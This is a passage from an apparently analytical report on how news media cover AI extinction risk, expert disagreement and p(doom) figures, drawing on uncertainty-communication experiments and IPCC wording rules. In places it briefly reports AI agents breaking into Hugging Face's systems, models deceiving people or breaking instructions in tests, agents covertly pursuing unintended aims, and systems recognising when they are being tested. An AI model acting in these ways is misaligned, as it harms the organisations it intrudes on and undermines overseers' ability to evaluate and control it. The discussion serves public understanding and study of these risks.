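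Official language can also reflect political choices. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who build them. The climate term "human-caused warming" at least identifies humans as responsible. Salvaggio has a point about the definition, but "erases" is too strong, because the panel's report devotes a whole section to how few companies make the decisions.

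### What the peer-reviewed papers show

Academic journals don't provide a consensus on AI risk either. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases for articles on AI and existential risk and found 233. After they removed duplicates and papers that barely touched the subject, 81 remained.

Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. One paper argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another suggested that systems built on language models could cut the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. They think such calculations make their authors seem more objective than the methods justify. They also found AGI "notoriously ill-defined", and almost no discussion of the chips, money and politics that any future AI depends on. One of the few exceptions was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits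 and declining research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence doubtful, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

The review gives journalists good reason not to call the science settled, but it can't show how opinion divides. Bareis and colleagues didn't count how many papers accepted or rejected a claim, as Naomi Oreskes had for climate change. A count would have meant little, because searches for terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI" mostly find papers by people who consider the subject worth writing about. They couldn't have counted silence as agreement either. Researchers who didn't mention the cause of warming in a climate paper often took human influence for granted, but we can't infer what AI researchers think about extinction from a paper that doesn't mention it.

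The search also came before much of the experimental work on deceptive models, and it excluded the blogs and unreviewed papers where much of the debate takes place. The review is therefore stronger evidence that the academic literature was weak in 2024 than it is that the danger is small.

### Agreement, claim by claim

The question of whether there is a consensus on AI risk has no single answer. In the table, "broad agreement" means both assessments state the claim without reporting serious dissent. Nobody has measured the exact level of support, and the UN panel says its members needn't endorse every point.

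| Claim | State of expert opinion |
|---|---|
| AI's abilities have improved quickly | Broad agreement |
| Models sometimes deceive people or break instructions in tests | Broad agreement that it happens, dispute about what it implies |
| Nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI | Broad agreement |
| AI will become able to escape control permanently | Disputed |
| AI with that ability would use it | Disputed |
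| AI will probably cause human extinction | Disputed, with estimates from near zero to near certainty |

Researchers also largely agree that the problem deserves study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities. But readers can easily mistake a "consensus" on research priorities for a consensus on danger, and people can want to study a risk precisely because they don't know how large it is.

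The agreed claims are weaker than they may sound. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a statement by Bengio that science "cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Scientists couldn't guarantee that for many other technologies either, so his statement is little evidence of how likely the harm is.

The headline *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) made the warning more definite by changing "cannot guarantee" to "could cause", although the article's first sentence restored the original meaning. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story, was close to the panel's own statement that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic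 harm to science* described a danger to science itself, apparently by combining two parts of Bengio's sentence.

### Two opposite errors

A journalist who applies the climate lesson too eagerly to AI risk will treat an unresolved dispute as settled. The BBC could tell its staff that they didn't need a "denier" because the evidence for human-caused warming was overwhelming. An editor who used the same rule to keep LeCun or Narayanan out of a story on extinction would be excluding people whose arguments nobody has refuted. A writer who dismisses the subject as science fiction and leaves out Hinton and Bengio makes the same mistake in the other direction.

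The opposite error is to treat a partly settled matter as open. Suppose a reporter covers the Hugging Face break-in and, for balance, quotes someone who thinks AI will never wipe out humanity. That person may well be right, but the quotation gives readers the impression that the agents may not have broken in, when the dispute is about what the break-in means for future systems. "Experts disagree" can then become an excuse to do nothing about security that has already failed, even though the disagreement is about extinction.

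Both errors come from choosing one label for the whole subject. A single story can make both if its headline presents extinction as the scientific view and its body treats documented behaviour as one side's opinion.

### Is AI where climate science was in 1990?

Balanced coverage of climate change was probably fair in 1990, when the IPCC still thought the warming could be largely natural. The study of AI risk is closer to the climate science of 1990 than to that of 2007. Its assessment bodies are new, and the UN panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

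The argument about causes is also similar. Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, just as few scientists in 1990 disputed the temperature records. The panel's "default interpretation" of the break-in is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more worried that current training methods may give agents aims that nobody intended, which the agents then pursue covertly. A reporter should give both explanations, since the panel does.

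Climate science in 1990 had advantages that AI research lacks. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and each further year of measurements would help show how much of the warming it caused. More tests of today's AI may not settle what a much more capable system would do, especially if that system can recognise when it is being tested.

Comparing AI risk today with climate change in 1990 also suggests that the sceptics will lose again, because readers now know how the argument about warming ended. Today's evidence doesn't guarantee that result for AI, just as the evidence available in 1990 didn't guarantee it for the climate.

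Even if AI research is heading for a similar consensus, it may not reach it in time to be useful. The IPCC took 17 years to go from its cautious first report to a probability above 90% that humans were responsible for global warming. AI researchers would have that long if AGI arrives around 2050, as the median expert on one panel expects, but not if the AI Futures Project is right that AI will be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

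## Experiments on how audiences read uncertainty

Researchers need experiments to learn how readers interpret a newspaper giving two sides equal space, because content analyses measure only the coverage itself. They randomly assign people to read different versions of a text, then compare the groups' answers. They often report the difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At a *d* of 0.2, the average person in the higher-scoring group would rank at about the 58th percentile of the other group, and at 0.5, at about the 69th. Most of these experiments are about vaccines, the climate and official statistics, and only a few are about AI.

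### Quoting both sides

The communication researchers Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke studied coverage of the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. In several experiments with colleagues, they had some participants read newspaper articles that gave only the expert view that there is no link, while others read articles that balanced this view with claims of a link. Those who read the balanced articles thought experts were less certain and more divided. The articles were their only source of information about expert opinion, so it was reasonable to infer a split from two opposing quotations.

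In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether opposing quotations still mislead people who know exactly how many experts are on each side. In his first three experiments, people estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films from a table that counted each film's positive, mixed and negative reviews. Critics had largely agreed that five of the films were good and had given the other five mixed reviews. One group also read an excerpt from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative, labelled as such.

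The people who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film, with a *d* of 0.29 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. In the third, Koehler asked people to rate each excerpt so that they would pay attention to it, and the effect grew to 0.59. Even then, the average estimate for the good films was only slightly lower with the excerpts (84 out of 100) than without them (89). The excerpts had a much larger effect on people's general impression of how much critics agree, lowering it by about one standard deviation.

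Koehler then used real answers from a panel of leading American economists. Each of the 393 participants saw one statement and the percentages of the panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. Some participants also read one comment from each side.

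The paired comments made the economists seem less united on the questions where they largely agreed, and made little difference where they were divided. Participants who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the high-consensus questions to guide government policy. These effects were modest, accounting for about 3% and 2% of the variation in answers, respectively. Koehler measured perceived agreement in three ways, and found no clear effect on one of them, participants' predictions of how 20 more economists would answer.

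Anyone could have calculated some of the answers from the table. For instance, Koehler asked how likely two randomly chosen economists were to share an opinion. For the carbon tax this is about 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or 87%, and for the minimum wage about 35%. Few people do such calculations, and a vivid quotation is easier to remember than a percentage. Koehler suggests that readers may also fail to account for how he chose the comments, or may sort opinion into two camps and assume the split is closer to even than it is.

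Telling readers plainly where experts stand still helps. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when it appeared next to a mainstream view and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), participants gave the contrarians less weight after reading a statement emphasising the broad consensus. This is compatible with Koehler's finding that quotations still had some effect when all participants saw the numbers, because Imundo and Rapp compared readers who saw a consensus statement with readers who didn't. Dixon, Clarke and colleagues found that a photograph of scientists who held the majority view made the numbers more effective at protecting readers' own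 beliefs about vaccines.

Other experiments found weaker effects or none. Koehler describes a 2004 experiment on climate news in which adding a scientist who disagreed had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed.

If Koehler's results carry over to AI, opposing quotations would mislead readers most in stories about things that experts largely accept, such as the rapid improvement in AI's abilities. Experts are divided on whether AI will cause extinction, so a pair of opposing quotations may not make them seem much more divided than they are, but it could still hide the views in between. The economists in Koehler's experiment could only agree, disagree or be uncertain, so it can't show whether readers who see 0.01% next to 99% forget that many researchers say 5%.

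### A range or a vague caveat

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website. They tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces an audience's trust. In the first experiment, some participants read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other groups read similar texts about tigers in India and global temperatures.

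Trust in the number averaged 4.52 when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The table shows the combined results of the four online experiments, in each case compared with a text that mentioned no uncertainty.

| Effect on readers (*d*) | Numerical range | Explicit sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Number seems more uncertain | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
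| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers of the sentence had good reason to trust the number less, because they didn't know how wrong it might be. A range shows how far the true figure is likely to be from the estimate, and suggests that somebody has worked this out.

Calling a figure "estimated" did not make people see it as more uncertain, so a headline that says a researcher "estimates" a p(doom) of 10% may sound as definite as one without the word. Doubling or halving the width of the range also made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Readers who don't know how precise such figures usually are may see little difference between a p(doom) of "5% to 15%" and one of "1% to 50%".

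In the BBC experiment, 1,531 people read a real story on unemployment that gave the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues later ran an experiment on 10,519 people with Covid-19 statistics (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). They found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source.

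The experiments all used numbers that someone can count or measure, unlike Amodei's 10% to 25%. Readers may trust his range as they have learned to trust official statistics, or they may see that it isn't based on counts or measurements and trust it less. P(doom) is also itself a probability, so a range around it expresses uncertainty about an estimate that already expresses uncertainty. The experiments did not test how readers interpret such a range.

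### Why a quarrel does more harm than a range

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They counted an effect as negative if uncertainty made people believe a message less, find it less credible or be less willing to follow its advice. Most of the negative effects came from disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence, and disagreement never had a positive effect overall. Giving ranges or probabilities had positive effects or none. Admitting a gap in knowledge sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

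The researchers offer several explanations for why disagreement between experts might weaken belief in a claim more than a range does. People seem to dislike conflict more than vagueness. They may also average the opinions they hear, so a dissenter pulls the average away from the claim. And a dissenting expert is evidence that the claim is wrong, whereas a range only indicates how precise the claim is.

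One news story might quote a researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% but thinks anything from 1% to 30% is reasonable. Another might quote one researcher who says 1% and a second who says 30%. The lowest and highest figures are the same in both stories, but readers can accept everything the researcher in the first story says, while the second story forces them to conclude that at least one expert is badly wrong. They usually can't tell which, so it is sensible for them to trust both experts less.

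Newer reviews weaken the claim that disagreement among scientists is harmful but ranges are not. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined the results of 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. Disagreement and technical uncertainty (ranges and probabilities) both made attitudes slightly more negative (*d* = −0.12 and −0.15), though the second figure comes from only three results. Neither affected credibility. Disagreement made people feel noticeably more uncertain (*d* = 0.41), while technical uncertainty hardly did (*d* = 0.13). Disagreement may therefore differ from ranges more in how unsettled it makes the science seem than in whether people believe the scientists.

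*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. Most of those studies used invented communicators, and people may react differently to a real speaker they already admire or dislike, such as Elon Musk.

The effect also depends on the subject and the reader. In *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested their four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans. Disagreement had some negative effects in a text about climate change, but not in texts about labels on genetically modified food or about dangerous machinery. In other research, people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about the climate than people who expected science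 to provide absolute truths.

In this research, an effect is called "negative" if it makes the message less convincing, even when it leaves readers better informed. Readers who come to doubt vaccines because a story invented a dispute have been misled, but a story that accurately reports expert disagreement about whether AI will cause extinction informs readers even if it makes them less sure of either view. An experiment that measures only belief in the message can't distinguish these two results.

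### Consensus as a gateway

Climate campaigners repeat that 97% of scientists agree because they hope the figure will change what people think about the climate. The gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015, explains how this could happen. A message about consensus raises a person's estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate makes the person more likely to believe that the climate is changing, that humans are responsible and that this is worrying. Those beliefs increase support for action.

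The first step is well established. When people read that nearly all climate scientists agree, they raise their estimates of the agreement, often by a lot. The later effects on belief and support for action are much smaller, as one would expect if each step passes on only part of the change. For example, if a message raised the perceived consensus by 15 points and each further step passed on a fifth of the change, belief would rise by 3 points and support for action by 0.6, a change that only a very large experiment could detect.

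The legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed the original experiment and argued that the message had not convincingly changed support for action compared with the control group. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that their model predicts an indirect effect, in which the message changes people's beliefs and those beliefs change their support. They later reported a larger replication. This indirect effect is hard to establish because experimenters can assign the message at random but not the beliefs. People who trust scientists may both give higher estimates of the consensus and worry more, without the estimate causing the worry. There is therefore good evidence that consensus messages correct a misperception, but weaker evidence that the correction leads people to support new policies.

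Some people may react against a consensus. Gustafson and Rice describe a 2014 experiment in which researchers varied the share of experts said to agree about an environmental policy (such as 60%, 80% or 98%). More agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who didn't, possibly because they saw near-unanimity as a sign of collusion.

AI researchers have no consensus on extinction comparable to the 97% agreement among climate scientists that humans are causing global warming. The claim that "half of AI researchers" see at least a 10% risk of extinction resembles a consensus message, and if the gateway model is right, it could have made people more worried by exaggerating what researchers had said. The model also implies that an accurate report of the disagreement could leave some readers less worried than a one-sided warning would, but that is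 no reason for journalists to leave the disagreement out.

### Headlines about extinction

Critics say that stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

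The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely within ten years.

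One result suggests that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, enough that some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which chance could easily explain. The second experiment's result was therefore probably due to chance, although a small effect remains possible.

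The experiments tested a narrower question than the one critics raise. Participants could rate every risk as serious, but editors and lawmakers have limited space and time and must choose which risks to address. Critics such as Karl Bode are at least as worried about what journalists and lawmakers neglect as about how individual readers feel after five headlines. In the university's press release, which AlphaGalileo carries as *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The headline is less careful, because it can be read as a finding about the risks themselves instead of people's opinions of them.

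### An evening at Harvard

Hearing the argument at length may change people's estimates more than reading headlines does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before taking questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

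According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved the most, with nine of the 15 giving a higher answer afterwards and none giving a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one.

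People also became more confident, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among those who had known little. Kestin and Soares read this as people updating their beliefs with a sense of greater clarity. But an hour with a persuasive speaker can make newcomers more confident whether or not the speaker is right.

The study has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of answering the same questions twice, or of feeling that the organisers hoped for a higher number. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study. The self-selected audience had come to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them didn't complete both surveys. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the percentages are conditional on that assumption. The study is reasonable evidence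 that one evening can shift the views of some interested newcomers, but it can't show how a news story affects people who weren't looking for one.

### What polls have asked

Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, using the wording of the 2023 statement that Hinton and Altman signed. Agreement was 93% before the event and 96% afterwards. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 70% agreed with the same statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did.

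Different groups answered in different years, so the figures don't form a trend. They also don't measure anyone's p(doom). A voter who puts the risk at 1% may agree that it should be a priority, because even a 1% chance of everyone dying is high, while a voter who puts it at 20% may disagree, perhaps because they think nothing can be done. A headline saying that 70% of voters "fear extinction from AI" would therefore overstate the poll's result.

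All three surveys predate the September 2026 news coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate. To find out whether that coverage changed opinion, a pollster would need to have asked similar samples the same question shortly before and after it. Even then, a change could reflect other events, such as the summer's news of AI systems breaking into companies' computers. Comparing people who had heard about the estimate with people who hadn't would not isolate its effect either, because people already worried about AI are more likely to read such news.

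### A missing experiment

Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk that people read about, and all participants in the Harvard study heard the same speaker. So neither study can show whether a 10% estimate alarms readers more than a 1% estimate, or what happens when a second expert disagrees. Experiments that vary a p(doom) or the amount of disagreement among AI experts are hard to find, if any exist. The closest is the experiment in which college graduates gave far lower estimates of AI risk after seeing examples of rare events, but it tested how people produce estimates rather than how they interpret them.

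A suitable experiment would randomly assign readers to versions of a short news story that differ in only one passage. Every version would describe the same outcome (human extinction) and period (ten years).

| Version | What the story says about the risk |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Words only | A researcher says AI could kill everyone |
| One number | The researcher puts the chance at 10% |
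| Range | The researcher says 10%, but anything from 1% to 30% is reasonable |
| Quarrel | One researcher says 1% and another says 30% |
| Spread | Of 20 researchers, one says 1%, one says 30% and the rest say about 10% |

Comparing the range with the quarrel, which has the same lowest and highest figures, would show whether disagreement itself affects readers. Comparing the quarrel with the spread would show whether readers forget the people whose estimates fall in the middle. Another group could read that the researcher sees a 90% chance of no such catastrophe, to test whether the framing effect Kahneman and Tversky found with an imaginary disease also applies to p(doom).

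Participants would then say what the number referred to, how many researchers out of 100 they thought would give an estimate of at least 10%, and what their own estimate was. They would also rate their trust in the researcher and the journalist, and their support for specific policies on future and present harms. A proper test of distraction would require them to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of harm. Participants should answer the same questions again two weeks later, because a short-lived effect matters less.

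The smaller the effect researchers want to detect, the more participants they need. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16/*d*² people. Detecting an effect as large as the vague sentence had on trust in the unemployment figure (0.55) would take about 50 people per group, while detecting one as small as the range had (0.15) would take about 700. Testing all six versions in the table for the smaller effect would therefore take about 4,200 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment. More would be needed to allow for several comparisons and for people who drop out before the second round.

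The most useful measure would be accuracy. If the estimates in the spread version came from a real panel, the researchers could tell participants so and check which version led to the most accurate guesses about that panel. They could then judge a headline by whether it informs readers about expert opinion, regardless of whether it raises or lowers their fear.

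## Editorial rules for reporting disputed probabilities

Guidance written specifically for p(doom) is hard to find, so editors who want to report expert opinion accurately have to adapt rules from science news, climate assessments and general coverage of AI.

### Saying where experts stand

The journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody proposed weight-of-evidence reporting in a 2005 Nieman Reports article of the same name. She had some sympathy for the norm of balance, which lets reporters convey that the truth is somewhere among the competing claims. But researchers found that readers of balanced stories concluded that nobody knew what was true.

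Her example of weight-of-evidence reporting was a story in Science about fears that a warming climate would shut down the Atlantic currents that keep Europe mild. The reporter included scientists who still worried about a collapse, but made clear that most specialists thought it less likely than other disasters. Like AI extinction, the collapse was a possible catastrophe that nobody had observed. But the reporter could draw on a meeting where specialists had reached a conclusion, while the official assessments of AI contain no conclusion about extinction.

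Dunwoody (2014) describes in *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism* how she later tested the idea with stories about two theories of how the brain recognises faces. Half the stories began with a statement of which theory most scientists favoured. People who read those stories were more likely to name that theory as the scientists' choice, and therefore more likely to believe it themselves. Dunwoody cautioned that one experiment proves little. The experiment also used a topic on which scientists had a clear favourite and few readers have strong feelings, neither of which is true of AI catastrophe.

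### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC asks its authors to judge likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is the chance that something happens. Confidence, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), concerns whether the underlying data, models and analyses are correct. In the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010), which set out rules for the panel's 2014 assessment, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues tell authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors then use these ratings to judge their confidence on a scale from very low to very high.

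A single probability can't show both how likely an event is and how much evidence supports the estimate. Suppose two engineers each say that a type of valve has a 10% chance of failing. One has tested 1,000 valves, of which 100 failed, and the other has tested ten, of which one failed. Someone betting today on a single valve could treat the two estimates alike. But if each engineer then sees five failures in ten more tests, the first estimate rises to 10.4% (105 in 1,010) and the second to 30% (6 in 20).

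A low-confidence 10% should therefore change a lot when new evidence arrives, and research that might change it is worth more. Readers who know this won't take a large revision as proof that the expert was careless. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% rests on even less evidence than the estimate from the ten valves, because nobody has observed a case.

Under the IPCC's rules, authors give a probability only if their confidence in it is high or very high. Readers can therefore assume that a bare percentage in an IPCC report has good support, but they can't assume this of one in a newspaper. When scientists poorly understand a process or can't measure it, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to describe only the evidence and the agreement. Human extinction from AI would probably get "limited evidence, low agreement" and no percentage. Authors may not express ignorance as "about as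 likely as not", which means 33% to 66%. Scott Alexander, by contrast, advises someone who knows nothing to say 50%.

These rules don't tell authors to ignore poorly understood disasters. Authors should describe unlikely outcomes with very large consequences, in words if they have no numbers, and explain how they reached each judgement. Several other rules would suit a reporter collecting p(doom) estimates:

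- Rate a conditional finding separately from its condition. An expert may be fairly sure that superintelligence would be disastrous but very unsure that anyone will build it.
- Give both halves of a probability (a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving) to limit framing effects.
- Have experts write down their own estimates before they discuss them, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident. Geoffrey Hinton's usual figure, for example, already reflects his colleagues' views.

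### How readers interpret "very unlikely"

Using words instead of numbers to avoid false precision can leave readers with different probabilities in mind. The IPCC gives its likelihood terms fixed meanings, but *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that few readers share them. Volunteers at the University of Illinois read sentences from an IPCC report and gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could have meant. The table shows how many gave a range entirely within the official one.

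| Term | Official meaning | Matched without the definitions | Matched with the definitions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test, and most of the other answers overlapped the official range. But about half the volunteers thought "very unlikely" meant a range entirely above 10%, even when they could look up the definition. Some sentences had confusing double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not" become more frequent. That probably isn't the main explanation, since answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

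*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), a larger study in 24 countries, also found that readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when each term had its numerical range beside it, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the official meanings.

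*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommended that the panel always print the range and change its definitions to fit ordinary usage. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, one IPCC author had seen no need for change because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the existing terms. However, policymakers who misunderstood the terms would have had no reason to object.

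If the same tendency applies to AI, an expert who calls extinction "very unlikely", meaning 5%, could leave many readers thinking of a higher figure. Printing the 5% prevents this but may make the estimate seem better founded than it is. A reporter can avoid both problems by giving the number and saying how much evidence supports it.

### Rules for covering AI

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, added guidance on AI in 2023. It tells journalists to beware of far-fetched claims by developers and not to quote company representatives on the power of their technology without checking what they say. It also asks journalists to explain who profits from a tool and whom it may harm. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the expanded chapter in the 2026 edition tells writers who mention an "AI agent" to explain its specific use.

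Garance Burke, who wrote the original guidance, told the Reuters Institute that talk of "breakthrough" or "revolutionary" tools is often thinly disguised marketing. The rule against unchecked company claims should cover frightening claims as well as flattering ones. Several reporters published Hubinger's estimate without first seeking an independent opinion, as this rule would require.

Columbia Journalism Review's *How to report better on artificial intelligence* includes advice on which experts to consult. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, recalled a story in which a company claimed its AI would revolutionise mental health care, and pointed out that the relevant experts are people who know how therapy works. Nobody has comparable expertise in human extinction, but a virologist can assess whether AI could help someone make a deadlier virus, and a security engineer can assess whether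 a model could copy itself to another company's servers.

Under the New Zealand Science Media Centre's checklist for ordinary science stories, reporters should state the source, the type and size of the study, and its main limitations. A reporter applying the checklist to Hubinger's estimate would say that it came from a social media post, that it was one person's estimate, and that its main limitation was that he hadn't explained how he reached the number.

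The most directly relevant advice comes from the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. He asks editors to keep words such as "could" in headlines and to say in the opening paragraphs whether a claim rests on an experiment, a forecast or a hypothetical scenario. He also asks them to explain whether a probability is someone's judgement or the output of a specified model, and to disclose the speaker's interests without treating them as proof of insincerity.

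Davila Montenegro also explains that a story giving a date for extinction has to support several claims. If the date is 2030, the story must support the claims that by then dangerous AI will exist, someone will deploy it, it will defeat safeguards and it will kill everyone. A reporter can ask for evidence on each step but shouldn't simply multiply guessed probabilities, because the steps may be linked. For example, an AI that can defeat one safeguard may be able to defeat the next.

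### Take the warnings seriously, or investigate who gives them

Critics of AI coverage disagree about its main fault. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which funds reporting on AI, thinks newsrooms have been too dismissive. In *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025, the center's grants director, Hashim, urged newsrooms to stop treating AGI as a marketing stunt, put more reporters on it and examine what it would mean for war, policing and inequality. He feared they would repeat the failure he saw in climate coverage since James Hansen warned Congress in 1988. That comparison is shaky, because early American climate coverage did emphasise human causes. But his argument that the public should have a say before companies build AGI doesn't depend on it.

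*The Case for Journalism on AI*, an early 2025 forum post by one of Hashim's colleagues, repeated his estimate that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time. Readers objected to the suggestion that sceptical coverage was a failure of journalism, and the writer agreed that the charge of marketing had some basis. One commenter thought even an article dismissing AGI as nonsense could be excellent, but complained that writers rewrite press releases or express distaste for Silicon Valley instead of giving reasons.

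More coverage won't help if reporters only repeat numbers. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complained that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". The complaint fits much of the September coverage. But Jones goes too far in claiming that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, since METR has attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to help from AI.

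In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Émile Torres (2026) says reporters should study their sources' ideology, and lists seven questions that anyone covering the race to superintelligence should be able to answer. Torres spent ten years in what critics call the TESCREAL movement, whose name is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres says Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon belong to the movement.

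For a p(doom) story, the most useful of these questions is what the source means by an existential catastrophe. In Torres's account, the term originally covered anything that prevents a spacefaring "posthuman" utopia. Someone using it that way might count a world of contented people who never leave Earth as doom, but not a world in which digital successors replace us. A reporter who assumes that both speakers in a debate mean "everyone dies" could misreport which of them thinks human extinction is more likely.

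A source's ideology is a reason to ask harder questions, but it doesn't show that a warning is false. The surveys of AI researchers also show that concern isn't limited to one movement. Torres makes a prediction too, that superintelligence aligned with the movement's values would probably end our species, and a reporter should also ask for evidence of that prediction.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that insiders deserve less attention because working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators and most of their predictions have been wrong. Their record is more mixed than Ball suggests, since the heads of AI companies did best in Todd's comparison of forecasts of AI progress.

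Readers may mainly want to know whom to believe. Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage of the debate leaves us "uncomfortably short on answers". Reporters could have supplied some of those answers, but nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and a newspaper that claimed to know would mislead its readers.

### Leaving the number out

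A newsroom could refuse to print personal probabilities. This would keep readers from mistaking a famous person's guess for a measurement, and reporters would have to describe the risk in other ways. But words are vaguer than numbers, so two experts who both call the risk "serious" may have estimates that differ tenfold without readers knowing. The rule is also hard to follow when the story is about the estimates themselves, and even Shendruk printed a table of the ones she was criticising.

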